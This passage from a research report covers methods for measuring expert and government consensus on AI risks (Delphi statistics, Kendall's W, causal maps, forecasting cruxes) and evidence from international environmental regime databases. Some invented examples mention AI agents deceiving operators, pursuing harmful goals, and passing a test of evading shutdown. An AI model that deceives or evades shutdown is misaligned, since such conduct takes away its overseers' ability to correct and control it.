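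Delphi researchers have no common standard for consensus. *Exploring the Potential of Emerging Technologies*, a Delphi survey on the care of older people, set the threshold at 70 per cent agreement but noted that others had used anything from 50 to 97 per cent. If 15 of 20 experts thought that AI could help a novice make a pathogen, they would have a consensus by the 70 per cent threshold but not by the higher one that Saeri and colleagues used. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the answers could therefore pick one that gives the result they want.

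A Delphi study does not have to end in consensus. Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, writes that consensus is not the technique's aim, although *Defining consensus* (2014) found that 98 of 100 sampled Delphi studies set out to assess it. Some researchers also measure stability, or whether answers have stopped changing between rounds. For instance, *Developing tailored intervention strategies for implementation of stratified care* treated stability and consensus as separate grounds for ending the survey. A panel can settle into two opposed camps, and such stable disagreement is as useful as consensus for testing the claim about agreements.

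When panel members drop out, opinion can appear to converge when it has not. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* followed a panel of 12. Agreement with one statement rose from 82 per cent in the opening round to 100 per cent in the next, when only 10 members replied, then fell to 92 per cent when all 12 answered. Overall agreement can also hide changes in conviction. The share who agreed "strongly" fell from 27 per cent to zero, then rose to 25 per cent. More rounds do not necessarily help. *Prevention and control of major non-communicable diseases in China* stopped after two because another was considered more likely to reduce the response rate than to improve the estimates.

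### What the statistics miss

Researchers usually report an average, which can hide almost any pattern of disagreement. The table shows three invented panels of 20 experts who rate a hazard's severity from 1 to 5. The interquartile range is the difference between the ratings one-quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ordered list.

| Ratings | Mean | Interquartile range | Share within one point of the median |
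|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 choose 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 choose 1 and 10 choose 5 | 3 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 choose 1, 8 choose 3 and 8 choose 4 | 3 | 1 | 80% |

The mean is the same in every row, even though half the panel in the middle row thinks the hazard is negligible and the other half thinks it is catastrophic. The mean also obscures disagreement in real surveys, though the splits are milder. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the mean response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was close to neutral, but safety researchers mostly disagreed while industry respondents leaned towards agreement.

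The interquartile range shows the even split, but it leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the ratings. In the last row, a fifth of the experts see almost no danger, yet the range is only 1, which many Delphi studies accept as consensus on a five-point scale. These ratings would not count as consensus under the rule used by Saeri and colleagues, because only 80 per cent of them are within a point of the median.

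That cut-off may be popular partly because of a mistake. *Q sample construction*, a study of opinions on codeine dependence, traced it to earlier work that had used the interquartile deviation, which is half the interquartile range. A deviation of 1 is equivalent to a range of 2, so the original standard was looser than the one later researchers thought they were borrowing.

When experts rank hazards instead of rating them, researchers often use Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

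W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here *m* is the number of experts and *n* is the number of hazards. To find *S*, the researcher adds up the ranks given to each hazard, subtracts the average total from each total, and adds up the squared differences. The formula holds only if no expert ranks two hazards equally. *W* runs from 0 to 1.

If four experts all rank biological weapons first, loss of control second and job losses third, the ranks for each hazard add up to 4, 8 and 12. The average total is 8, so the squared differences from it sum to *S* = 16 + 0 + 16 = 32, and *W* = 12 × 32 / (16 × 24) = 1. If two of the four reverse the order, every total becomes 8 and *W* falls to 0. A large panel that ranked the hazards at random would also score close to 0, so a low *W* can mean either that experts are split into two opposing camps or that they have no shared views.

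*W* also doesn't measure how serious the experts think the hazards are. If one expert considered all three catastrophic and another considered them all trivial, *W* would still be 1 as long as they ranked them in the same order. In *Development of the long COVID*, a Delphi study that designed a quality-of-life scale, *W* was a fairly high 0.63 for the order of the items, but the ratings remained moderately dispersed.

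A statistically significant Kendall's *W* does not imply strong consensus. For *m* experts ranking *n* hazards, the usual test multiplies *W* by *m*(*n* − 1) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. With 30 experts and 10 hazards, a *W* of only 0.2 gives 54, well above the 16.9 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. This shows only that the experts did not rank the hazards at random, which is to be expected of people in the same profession.

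Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is most useful for checking whether people who classify documents do so consistently. It compares the disagreement that a researcher observes, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement to expect if the same labels had been handed out at random, *Dₑ*:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For example, two coders might read 100 ministerial speeches and record whether each mentions loss of control. If both answer "no" for 90 speeches and "yes" for 2, and they differ on the other 8, they agree on 92 per cent of the speeches. But because mentions are so rare, random labels in the same proportions would differ on only about 11.3 per cent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 8/11.3, or about 0.29, well below the 0.8 that Krippendorff recommends.

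Krippendorff's alpha is better suited to coders than to experts, because it can only detect agreement when ratings vary enough between items. For example, if every expert rated every hazard 4, apart from a few scattered 5s, no two experts would differ by more than a point on any hazard. Alpha would still be close to 0, because the observed disagreement would be nearly equal to the disagreement expected by chance.

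### Looking for a shared answer key

Cultural consensus analysis measures agreement from the pattern of answers across a whole questionnaire. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced the method for anthropologists, who often don't know the correct answers to the questions they ask. It assumes that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who are guessing do not. Tennis players, for example, would agree with one another about tennis more than people who have never played would.

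The method infers a shared answer key from how often each pair of respondents match. It assumes that each question has one answer that holds for the whole group, that people answer independently, and that each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. Let *Dᵢ* be that chance for person *i*, and let *L* be the number of possible answers. Two people match if both know the answer, or if at least one of them guesses and happens to hit on what the other says. The probability of a match is

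P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

A researcher who observes that two people match on a proportion *M* of the questions can turn this round:

DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1) / (L − 1)

Three experts give three equations with three unknowns, enough to solve for each expert's score, whereas a single pair gives one equation with two unknowns. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chen answer a list of yes-or-no questions about AI hazards. Anna and Ben give the same answer to 86 per cent of them, Anna and Chen to 81.5 per cent, and Ben and Chen to 78 per cent. The corresponding products of their scores are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying Anna's two products and dividing by the remaining one gives the square of her score, 0.81, so her score is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Chen. The researcher can thus estimate how much each expert knows without having the answer key, and can then infer the key by giving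 more weight to the experts with higher scores.

With four or more people there are more equations than unknowns, so researchers can test whether a single key exists. They use factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlations. If everyone shares one key, the largest factor should be several times the size of the next, and every respondent should have a positive value on it.

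Romney and colleagues tried the method on a general-knowledge quiz with 40 true-or-false questions. Its estimates of the 41 students' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with their actual scores, and the answer key it inferred was wrong on only one question. Most of the students wrongly believed that the surname of the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, and the key contained the same error because the method infers what a group believes, whether or not it is true.

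Romney and colleagues then applied the method to answers about 27 diseases from people in a Guatemalan town. On whether a disease was contagious, the largest factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and the next for only 8 per cent, so the townspeople clearly shared an answer key. On whether a disease needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, the two largest factors were almost equal, at 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 respondents had negative values on the larger one. The researchers reanalysed the answers of the 12 people with positive values to check whether the town contained two groups, each with its own key. These 12 did not share a key either, so the town lacked a coherent set of beliefs on that question.

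The same check would help with AI experts, because diplomats face a different problem when experts form two camps with coherent but opposite beliefs than when they have no settled beliefs. The method also works with small groups. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people who each know 70 per cent of the answers are enough to determine the answers to 95 per cent of a set of true-or-false questions with 99 per cent confidence, provided that they share the same answer key.

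The independence assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Experts who were taught by the same people may repeat the same error, which the model would count as knowledge. Members of a Delphi panel have read one another's answers by the second round, so only their first-round answers are suitable. The model would also give a low score to a lone dissenter who was right, although that matters little when testing the claim about agreements.

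### Comparing causal maps

Experts who agree on hazards may still disagree about mechanisms. One way to check is to draw causal maps, which are diagrams of the causal claims made by a person or in a document, with factors as points and claimed effects as arrows. The political scientist Robert Axelrod brought the method into the study of foreign policy in *Structure of Decision* (1976). He used it, for example, on the records of a British committee that debated policy towards Persia in 1918.

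Each arrow has a plus sign if the cause increases the effect and a minus sign if it reduces it. Multiplying the signs along a path shows whether the path's overall effect is an increase or a decrease. For example, if competition reduces testing and testing reduces accidents, the two minus signs multiply to a plus, so competition increases accidents.

A simple measure of similarity divides the number of links that two maps share by the number of different links in both maps together. Take two experts who both rate loss of control 5 out of 5 for severity:

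| Link | In Anna's map | In Ben's map |
|---|---|---|
| Competition reduces testing | Yes | Yes |
| Agent autonomy leads to loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Less testing leaves deceptive AI behaviour undetected | Yes | No |
| Undetected deception leads to loss of control | Yes | No |
| Reliance on AI agents erodes operators' skills | No | Yes |
| Weaker operator skills lead to loss of control | No | Yes |

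They share 2 of 6 links, an overlap of 0.33, despite full consensus on the hazard's severity. A survey of severity alone would show perfect agreement.

This disagreement could matter a lot in a negotiation. Anna's map has a path from competition through testing and deception to loss of control, so in her view a treaty requiring more testing would reduce the danger. Ben also thinks competition reduces testing, but his map has no arrow from testing to loss of control. He would expect the same treaty to achieve little, and might prefer rules on how companies train their human operators. The overlap score counts "competition reduces testing" as common ground, although only Anna connects it to loss of control. Researchers therefore need to compare the paths from each remedy to the harm as well as the individual links.

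The score also depends on how finely the coder divides the chain. If the coder merged Anna's two extra links into "less testing leads to loss of control", the overlap would rise to 2 out of 5, or 0.40. Merging Ben's two as well would raise it to 0.50, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. A score of 0.33 therefore means little by itself, but becomes informative when a researcher applies the same coding rules to several groups, or to the same group in different years.

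Another method gives every possible link a value of +1, −1 or 0, with 0 for no link, and adds up the differences between the maps. Anna and Ben would then be 4 points apart. This measure counts a contradiction as a bigger difference than an omission. If Ben had drawn an arrow showing that competition *increases* testing, that link would add 2 points to the distance, whereas a link that only one of them drew adds 1.

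An omission may not be a disagreement. Ben may just not have thought of deception while he was drawing. To check, researchers can collect everyone's links into one list and ask each person to accept or reject every item. But a list of every possible link grows quickly, because ten factors have 90 possible arrows between them. A fixed list also influences what respondents think about, which may make their maps look more alike than their unprompted reasoning is.

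### Finding where two forecasts part

Maps show which causes a person believes in but usually not how strong those causes are. To measure strength, a researcher can break a forecast into steps and ask for the probability of each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities are invented here, as in the other examples:

| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Companies deploy highly autonomous agents | 0.8 | 0.8 |
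| If so, some agents pursue harmful goals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If so, operators fail to stop them | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of all three | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Anna's forecast is ten times Ben's, but they disagree only about the last step. Better evidence on whether operators can shut down a misbehaving agent might bring their forecasts closer, while more evidence about the agents' goals probably would not.

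Experts can also reach the same forecast by opposite reasoning. If one gives the three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, both forecast 0.045. But the first thinks autonomous agents are very likely and mostly harmless, while the second thinks they are unlikely but dangerous.

The main weakness is that a single sequence leaves out other routes to the same harm. The number of steps also affects the result, because people who are unsure may give each step a middling probability. Ten steps at 0.7 multiply to less than 0.03, while five multiply to about 0.17.

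Forecasters also look for "cruxes", questions that events will soon settle and whose answers would change someone's estimate. Suppose Anna forecasts a 20 per cent chance of disaster and Ben forecasts 2 per cent, and the crux is whether any AI agent will pass a test of evading shutdown by 2030. Anna thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that one will. Her forecast of disaster would rise to 22 per cent if an agent passed and fall to 2 per cent if none did. Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, and his forecast would rise to 11 per cent after a pass and fall to 1 per cent otherwise. Weighted by these chances, each person's two possible forecasts average out to the original one. The gap between Anna and Ben would shrink from 18 points to 11 if an agent passed and to 1 if none did.

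The gap between their forecasts shrinks because they expected different results. If both had given an agent the same chance of passing, and Anna's forecast had stayed higher whether it passed or failed, the gap would on average have stayed at 18 points. So new evidence may not create consensus, even among people who interpret it honestly, if they disagree about events that the evidence doesn't bear on.

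### Reading what governments believe

Governments seldom fill in questionnaires, so researchers mostly infer governments' beliefs from documents. They choose comparable texts from each state and write a codebook that defines every category. At least two people then code the texts separately, and a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently they applied the categories.

A codebook for AI should have separate entries for the hazard, its cause, its victims and the proposed remedy. Two governments might both mention loss of control in their national strategies, while one blames companies that release untested systems and the other blames dependence on foreign models. Coders who recorded only the hazard would find a consensus, although the two governments would bring very different demands to a negotiation.

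National strategies usually pass through several ministries, so they represent an official position, but governments do not revise them often. Speeches appear more often and can reveal a change of view sooner, although ministers adjust them to the audience. Negotiating texts are closer to the decision. A state's opening submission shows what it wanted before bargaining began, and in many UN negotiations square brackets mark the passages still in dispute. The final text cannot be used to measure consensus, because it is the outcome to be explained.

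A government's public statements may not match its private beliefs. It can exaggerate a hazard to justify export controls, play it down to protect an industry, or repeat an ally's wording to avoid a quarrel. For instance, if Lawfare's analysis of the G7's 2025 statement on AI is right, the wording reflects American influence more than the beliefs of the other six governments. Silence is also ambiguous, since a government may say least about the dangers it treats as military secrets.

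Internal records are better evidence than public statements because officials have less reason to tailor them to outsiders, but archives often stay closed for decades. For current AI policy, researchers can interview officials or check whether a government commits money and staff to addressing a hazard it claims to fear. Spending is also an imperfect sign, since a government that believes a danger is serious may still do nothing if the remedy is expensive.

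### Who answers, and what they have in mind

All these measures depend on who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They recruited through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and an open self-nomination form. They acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. The experts rated most aspects of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge of it, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Specialists in a hazard know more about it, but they may have chosen the field because the hazard worried them.

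The panel's geography is a particular problem for a claim about international agreements. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Agreement on such a panel could be high even if American and Chinese experts, for example, disagreed widely. To detect that disagreement, researchers would need enough experts from each country to compare the groups.

Vague names for hazards can produce false consensus. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the category of weapons and cyberattacks covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary AI tool. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. The scenario in which governments and organisations adopt "pragmatic" mitigations has the same weakness, because the measures are unspecified and experts may have pictured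 different policies. Two experts could both expect mitigation to reduce the danger while each rejected the policy the other had in mind.

Vague terms can also make experts appear to disagree when they don't. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while an earlier forecasting tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths. An expert could give a high probability in the first study and a very low one in the second without contradicting themselves.

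Group methods add pressure to conform. In an open meeting, junior researchers may hesitate to contradict a famous colleague. The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous, but each expert still sees a chart of the panel's answers and may move towards the middle to avoid being the outlier. Saeri and colleagues argue that this feedback reduces artificial disagreement, since experts can correct misunderstandings and learn from one another's reasoning. Conformity and learning both make ratings converge, so convergence alone cannot show which one occurred. Researchers could separate them by showing half the panel only the written reasons and the other half only the chart. Unchanged ratings are also hard to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier ratings in later rounds to save time, and some experts may have left them unchanged because it was easier.

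## What do databases of past agreements show?

Two research projects, the Oslo-Seattle Project (14 regimes) and the International Regimes Database (23 regimes), have turned the histories of past agreements into ratings, so researchers can check statistically whether agreements work better when people understand the problem well. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) compared the two projects in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. Each of the three had worked on one of the projects, so they knew the data well but were partly assessing their own work.

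Fourteen regimes are too few for most statistics, so both teams split them into smaller units. They treated the components of a regime, such as the European protocols on different air pollutants, as separate cases, and also separated the periods before and after a major change. This gave the Oslo-Seattle team 44 cases, of which 37 were usable, and the other team 92 "elements". Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded 80 of these elements, and one expert coded the other 12, for a total of 172 codings.

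There is less evidence than these numbers suggest. Two protocols to the same convention share much of their membership and history, so they are not independent tests. Both datasets also include the regimes for the ozone layer, European air pollution, whaling, endangered species and oil pollution from ships. When the two projects produce similar results, it is partly because they describe some of the same events.

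### What the coders recorded

Coders for the International Regimes Database answered the question "Was the nature of the problem well understood?" on a five-point scale. *The International Regimes Database*, a file published with the data for the 2011 article, shows that the article's measure of uncertainty uses only this question. Coders for the other project rated the "level and scope of uncertainty" in the knowledge base on a four-level scale, according to the matching file, *The Oslo-Seattle Project Database*.

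Both ratings measure knowledge, not consensus. Knowledge and consensus probably go together in many cases, because experts have less to disagree about once the evidence is strong. But a result about knowledge supports the claim about consensus only to the extent that the two go together.

The International Regimes Database also contains information that measures consensus more directly. Its instructions for coders, *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996), include questions on whether the parties disagreed about the accuracy of the information on their options, or about the likely consequences of each option, and on which expert groups were active while the regime was forming. The 2011 article does not list these among its variables. Repeating the analysis with them would come much closer to testing whether consensus among governments matters.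 It would also cover beliefs about remedies, which the question about the nature of the problem leaves out.

The measure of malignancy, or how far states' interests conflict, is broader. Oslo-Seattle coders rated how the parties themselves saw the problem, from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). For the more malign problems, the 2011 article added points for asymmetry between the parties and for conflicts that reinforced one another. The other database averages two ratings, how incompatible the parties' interests were and how strong an incentive they had to break the rules.

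The Oslo-Seattle team measured effectiveness in two ways. "Behavioural change" compares what people and governments did with what they would have done without the regime. "Problem-solving" is how close the outcome came to the collective optimum, which is a much harder standard. The other database doesn't use a collective optimum. Its coders rated how far members complied and how much the problem changed, then rated how much the regime had contributed to each. The article multiplies each outcome rating by the matching contribution rating, so a regime scores zero on compliance if coders thought it had no part in it, however well members complied. This removes accidental compliance like that after the Soviet collapse, provided that the coders recognised it.

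All of this relies on experts' judgement in hindsight. An expert who knows that a regime succeeded may remember its problem as better understood than it seemed at the time, and that alone would create a correlation between knowledge and success. A second coder doesn't solve this, because both coders know the outcome. The ratings also leave much room for interpretation. For the regimes in both datasets, the two projects' ratings of malignancy did not differ systematically, but their ratings of power did. Where the power ratings differed, the International Regimes Database rated "pushers", the states that wanted more action, as stronger in about 70 per cent of cases.

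### How strongly understanding is related to success

Breitmeier and colleagues began with partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables move together after the influence of a third is removed. They calculated the correlation between uncertainty and effectiveness several times, each time controlling for a different rival factor, and averaged the results. They did the same for malignancy.

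| Outcome | Dataset | Uncertainty | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural change | Oslo-Seattle | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Problem-solving | Oslo-Seattle | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| Compliance | International Regimes Database | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Problem change | International Regimes Database | −0.20 | −0.31 |

Every figure for uncertainty is negative, so regimes tended to do worse when people understood the problem less well. The relationship is modest. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation associated with uncertainty, about 13 per cent for behavioural change and 4 per cent for problem change. The figure for problem-solving is not statistically significant, since it is based on at most 35 cases. In both datasets, understanding is more closely related to how states behave than to whether the problem shrinks, perhaps because many other forces affect the problem.

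The datasets differ on how much knowledge matters compared with interests. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, uncertainty is much more strongly related to failure than malignancy is. In the other database, malignancy matters about as much as uncertainty for compliance, and more for problem change. Power is also a strong alternative explanation. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the average partial correlation between behavioural change and a balance of power that favours pushers is 0.40, slightly stronger than the correlation for uncertainty.

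To estimate several influences at once, Breitmeier and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts an outcome with two values, such as high or low compliance. They also reduced uncertainty to two values, by grouping the two best-understood ratings together and the other three together. In their first model of compliance, the coefficient for uncertainty is −1.977. Coefficients in such a model are logarithms of odds, so the effect on the odds is

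e^(−1.977) ≈ 0.14

Moving from a well-understood problem to a less well-understood one therefore multiplies the odds of high compliance by about 0.14. If a regime on a well-understood problem had an 80 per cent chance of high compliance (odds of 4 to 1), the same regime on a poorly understood problem would have about a 36 per cent chance (odds of about 0.55 to 1).

This looks like a large effect, and the coefficient for uncertainty is even larger in the other models of compliance that include it. But the estimate is imprecise: the standard error of 0.649 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier of roughly 0.04 to 0.49, so poor understanding might halve the odds or almost eliminate them. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats 69 related cases as independent.

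The effect on problem change is weak. The coefficient is −0.395 in the first model, which multiplies the odds of a good result by 0.67, and it shrinks almost to zero when the model includes the depth of the rules. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The first model predicts the right outcome in 63 per cent of cases, compared with about half by chance. The International Regimes Database therefore provides fairly good evidence that understanding is associated with compliance, but little evidence that understanding by itself is associated with progress on the problem.

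Rules matter more consistently than knowledge in this database. Each step up a three-point scale of how deep and dense the rules are multiplies the odds of high compliance by about six. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as Downs and colleagues suspected, states complied mainly with rules that required little of them. But after controlling for the other factors, regimes with high compliance contributed less to solving the problem.

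Regimes themselves can also improve understanding. In the Oslo-Seattle data, a regime's contribution to knowledge has a partial correlation of 0.59 with behavioural change, well above that for uncertainty. The relationship is weaker in the other database. Some of the knowledge that accompanies successful agreements may therefore have come from the agreements themselves.

### Which combinations lead to success

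Regression is good at separating one influence from another, but a factor may matter only in combination with others. To look for combinations, Breitmeier and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for small numbers of cases. In its simplest form, the researcher gives every condition a value of yes or no, groups the cases that have the same combination of values, and checks which combinations led to success. If two successful combinations differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference and the researcher drops it. Here is an invented example:

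| Good knowledge | Majority voting | Powerful pushers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Yes | Yes | No | Success |
| Yes | No | Yes | Failure |
| No | Yes | Yes | Failure |

The two successful rows both combine good knowledge with majority voting. They differ only in the power of the pushers, so success by this route doesn't depend on that power. The third row shows that good knowledge is not enough without majority voting, even when the pushers are powerful.

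In the real Oslo-Seattle data, good knowledge appears in all but one of the routes to high effectiveness. The exception combines powerful pushers with high institutional capacity, such as majority voting, an active secretariat and fast-track procedures. In the International Regimes Database, good knowledge appears in every route to high compliance or to progress on the problem, but always with other conditions. Breitmeier and colleagues therefore conclude that a solid knowledge base is important in most routes to success but not sufficient.

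Knowledge is less important in explaining failure. Poor knowledge appears in six of the nine Oslo-Seattle routes to low effectiveness but not in the other three, and several routes to failure in the other database don't involve it either. Regimes can fail even when people understand the problem, for example because the rules are too shallow.

These findings rest on few cases. Breitmeier and colleagues required at least three observations for a route in the full Oslo-Seattle data and five in the other database, but only one for the benign Oslo-Seattle problems. The results also depend on where they drew the line between high and low scores. The method drops a condition only if the data contain an otherwise matching case without it. If few regimes with poorly understood problems also had good rules and powerful supporters, knowledge could stay in a route because the data included no regime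 that had the other conditions but lacked knowledge.

The kind of problem also makes a large difference. Every route to success in the International Regimes Database applies to benign problems. When Breitmeier and colleagues analyzed malign problems separately, they had only 10 or 11 usable cases and found no route that met their minimum requirements. The Oslo-Seattle data do contain routes for malign problems, such as good knowledge combined with high institutional capacity. The evidence that knowledge can help when states' interests conflict therefore comes mostly from the smaller Oslo-Seattle dataset.

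### Uncertainty and conflict together

Arild Underdal found an interaction in the Oslo-Seattle data that may be the most useful result for the claim about consensus. Malignancy was not decisive by itself, but a problem that was both malign and poorly understood did much worse than either feature would suggest. Good knowledge reduced the damage that conflicting interests did. He summarised the extremes as odds of success, where success means a significant or major improvement in behaviour:

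- The odds were 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, when a high-capacity system dealt with a fairly well-understood problem that was not malign.
- The odds were 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent, when a low-capacity system faced a malign problem with high uncertainty.

Three conditions differ between these cases, so the contrast can't show how much of the difference is due to knowledge. A government that improved the science on a malign problem should not expect its odds of success to rise from 1-to-8 to 19-to-1, because interests would still conflict and institutions would still be weak. The dataset is also so small that one case can change the odds considerably. If the 19-to-1 figure rested on 20 cases, reclassifying one success as a failure would reduce it to 9-to-1.

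An interaction of this kind is plausible. Shared knowledge may stop reluctant states from using scientific doubt as an excuse, or help negotiators aim the rules at the right activities, although it does not remove the incentive to free ride. In the other database, Breitmeier and colleagues found a similar but smaller interaction for problem change and none for compliance. In their regressions for problem change, a variable combining uncertainty with malignancy has a significant negative effect, although uncertainty alone does not. But this variable is the rounded average of the two scores, so it can show that the two features matter when taken together, but not that each makes the other worse.

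The relationship between power and compliance also depends on the type of problem. In the International Regimes Database, the correlation between compliance and the power of the states pushing for action is 0.53 when interests are most incompatible and −0.14 when they largely converge. The pattern reverses if malignancy is measured by the incentive to break the rules instead. A study of consensus on a malign problem would therefore need to record which states wanted action and how powerful they were, since a strong coalition could produce the same result as shared knowledge.

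### Agreements that weaken

The claim about consensus also covers whether states keep an agreement, so it matters whether the same factors can explain a decline in effectiveness. Breitmeier and colleagues tested this by comparing successive periods within the same regime. They combined the main conditions in the Oslo-Seattle model with the most important extra factor in each dataset, and assumed that effectiveness would rise or fall with the total score.

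The model did fairly well at identifying improvement. In the International Regimes Database, it correctly predicted 80 per cent of the observed increases in compliance and 82 per cent of those in problem change. But it predicted too many increases in compliance, and only 41 per cent of them took place. None of the declines it predicted happened, and it missed all the declines that did.

This may be because the causes of decline lie outside the model. Knowledge of a problem seldom goes backwards, so it is unlikely to explain why a regime loses support. A change of government or a new economic interest could weaken a regime without any change in what scientists know. The failure may also partly reflect a lack of examples, since there were only 19 transitions in the Oslo-Seattle data and around 50 in the other database.

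### The missing non-agreements

Both datasets contain only regimes that states created through legally binding agreements. They can therefore show whether knowledge is associated with success once an agreement exists, but not whether knowledge makes an agreement more likely. *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment* (Dietz 2015) raises this as a general objection to research on regimes, under the heading "No Variance on the Dependent Variable".

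The omission could hide a large effect. Suppose states consider 100 problems, half of them well understood. They conclude agreements on 40 of the 50 well-understood problems but on only 10 of the others, and 60 per cent of the agreements in each group succeed. Understanding would have made an agreement four times as likely, but a researcher who studied only the 50 agreements would find the same success rate in both groups and conclude that understanding made no difference.

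The opposite bias is also possible. States might sign agreements on poorly understood problems mainly to be seen to act, with rules that change little. Those agreements would do badly because of the motives behind them, but in the dataset, their failure would look like an effect of uncertainty.

The International Regimes Database records some failures, because Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues instructed coders to note any earlier negotiations on the same issue that had failed to create a regime. But states eventually created every regime in the database, so these failures delayed agreement rather than preventing it. Dietz compared two regimes, on the ozone layer and persistent organic pollutants, with two failed attempts to create one, on Arctic haze and forests. He found evidence that states tolerate scientific uncertainty better when it affects only the benefits of action and they expect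 the costs to be low. Four cases are too few to estimate how often uncertainty prevents an agreement, though they can suggest how it matters.

Nearly all the evidence is also environmental. The only exceptions in either dataset are two Oslo-Seattle regimes, on satellite communications and the spread of nuclear weapons. States can usually measure pollution or fish catches without exposing military secrets, and few of these problems involve a race for a strategic technology. The estimates may not carry over to subjects where measurement would expose such secrets or where states are racing for such a technology.

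### How often treaties work

Any effect of consensus has to be judged against how often treaties succeed in general. The figures from the two projects are fairly encouraging. Young reports that 50 per cent of the Oslo-Seattle cases changed behaviour and 35 per cent played a significant role in solving the problem. In the International Regimes Database, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where the problem improved. This figure excludes cases where the problem stayed the same or got worse, so it is not a success rate for all regimes.

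*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a much broader review, is less favourable. It collected 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that it took ten years and involved searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so the evaluated ones are a small selection, and researchers probably chose many of them because suitable data were available.

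These results differ partly because the studies use different methods. Young observes that political scientists' case studies tend to find that individual regimes matter, while economists' statistical studies tend to raise doubts. He suggests that each group's attitude to political institutions may play a part. The two regime databases draw on expert assessments and case studies, so they may reflect political scientists' optimism. The standards for success also differ. A regime that contributes to an improvement can do well in the databases even if it falls short of the effects its members intended.

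The review and the databases also differ on enforcement. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design feature negotiators control that might make treaties more effective, including those on the environment and human rights. In the International Regimes Database, regimes that relied on enforcement did about as well as those that tried to manage compliance through assistance and persuasion. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties that had an effect worked more through socialisation and the spread of norms than through longer-term legal processes. This fits theories in which states change their conduct because they see a problem differently, although norms are not causal beliefs.

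*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a review of this kind, sets out plans to compare treaties by policy area, enforcement mechanism and number of member states, and to check whether results depended on how researchers had studied them. Such comparisons can show which kinds of treaty work. To test the claim about consensus across as many treaties, researchers would also have to rate what experts and governments believed before each treaty, and find comparable problems on which states never signed one.

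## Why did states agree on ozone, fail on forests and struggle on climate?

Databases of existing agreements can't show why states sometimes fail to reach one. *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (Dimitrov, 2003) helps explain this by comparing a success with a failure. In 1987 states adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three years later the G7 governments called for a treaty on forests, but states have never concluded one.

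### Ozone and forests compared

Dimitrov divided scientific knowledge into knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its cross-border consequences, and asked which kinds were available when states negotiated. Earlier research had usually treated scientific knowledge as a single quantity. He drew on international scientific assessments, interviews and his own observation of UN forest negotiations.

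| Kind of knowledge | Ozone, 1987 | Forests, 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Poor: nobody had measured a significant global loss | Fair: estimates of forest loss were rough but usable |
| Causes | A plausible theory without proof | Fair: farming, logging and the policies that encourage them |
| Cross-border consequences | Good: a thinner layer would let more harmful radiation reach people in every country | Poor: most of the well-documented damage was local |

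Dimitrov concluded that reliable knowledge of shared consequences mattered most, because a government needs it to work out what it would lose if other states did nothing. The total amount of knowledge does not explain the outcome, since by that measure forests should have had at least as good a chance of an agreement as ozone. When a country clears its hillsides, the floods and soil loss harm its own villages. Forests also store carbon and shelter species that matter to the rest of the world, but in the 1990s scientists could not tell a government how much it would lose from a given area of felling in another country.

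At the 1992 Rio summit, Malaysia and India led the opposition to a forest treaty, and states settled for a non-binding statement of principles. A series of UN panels then discussed forests until 2000, when governments created a permanent forum instead of a treaty. If non-binding texts count as agreements, states did reach a very shallow agreement on forests and failed only to agree on a treaty.

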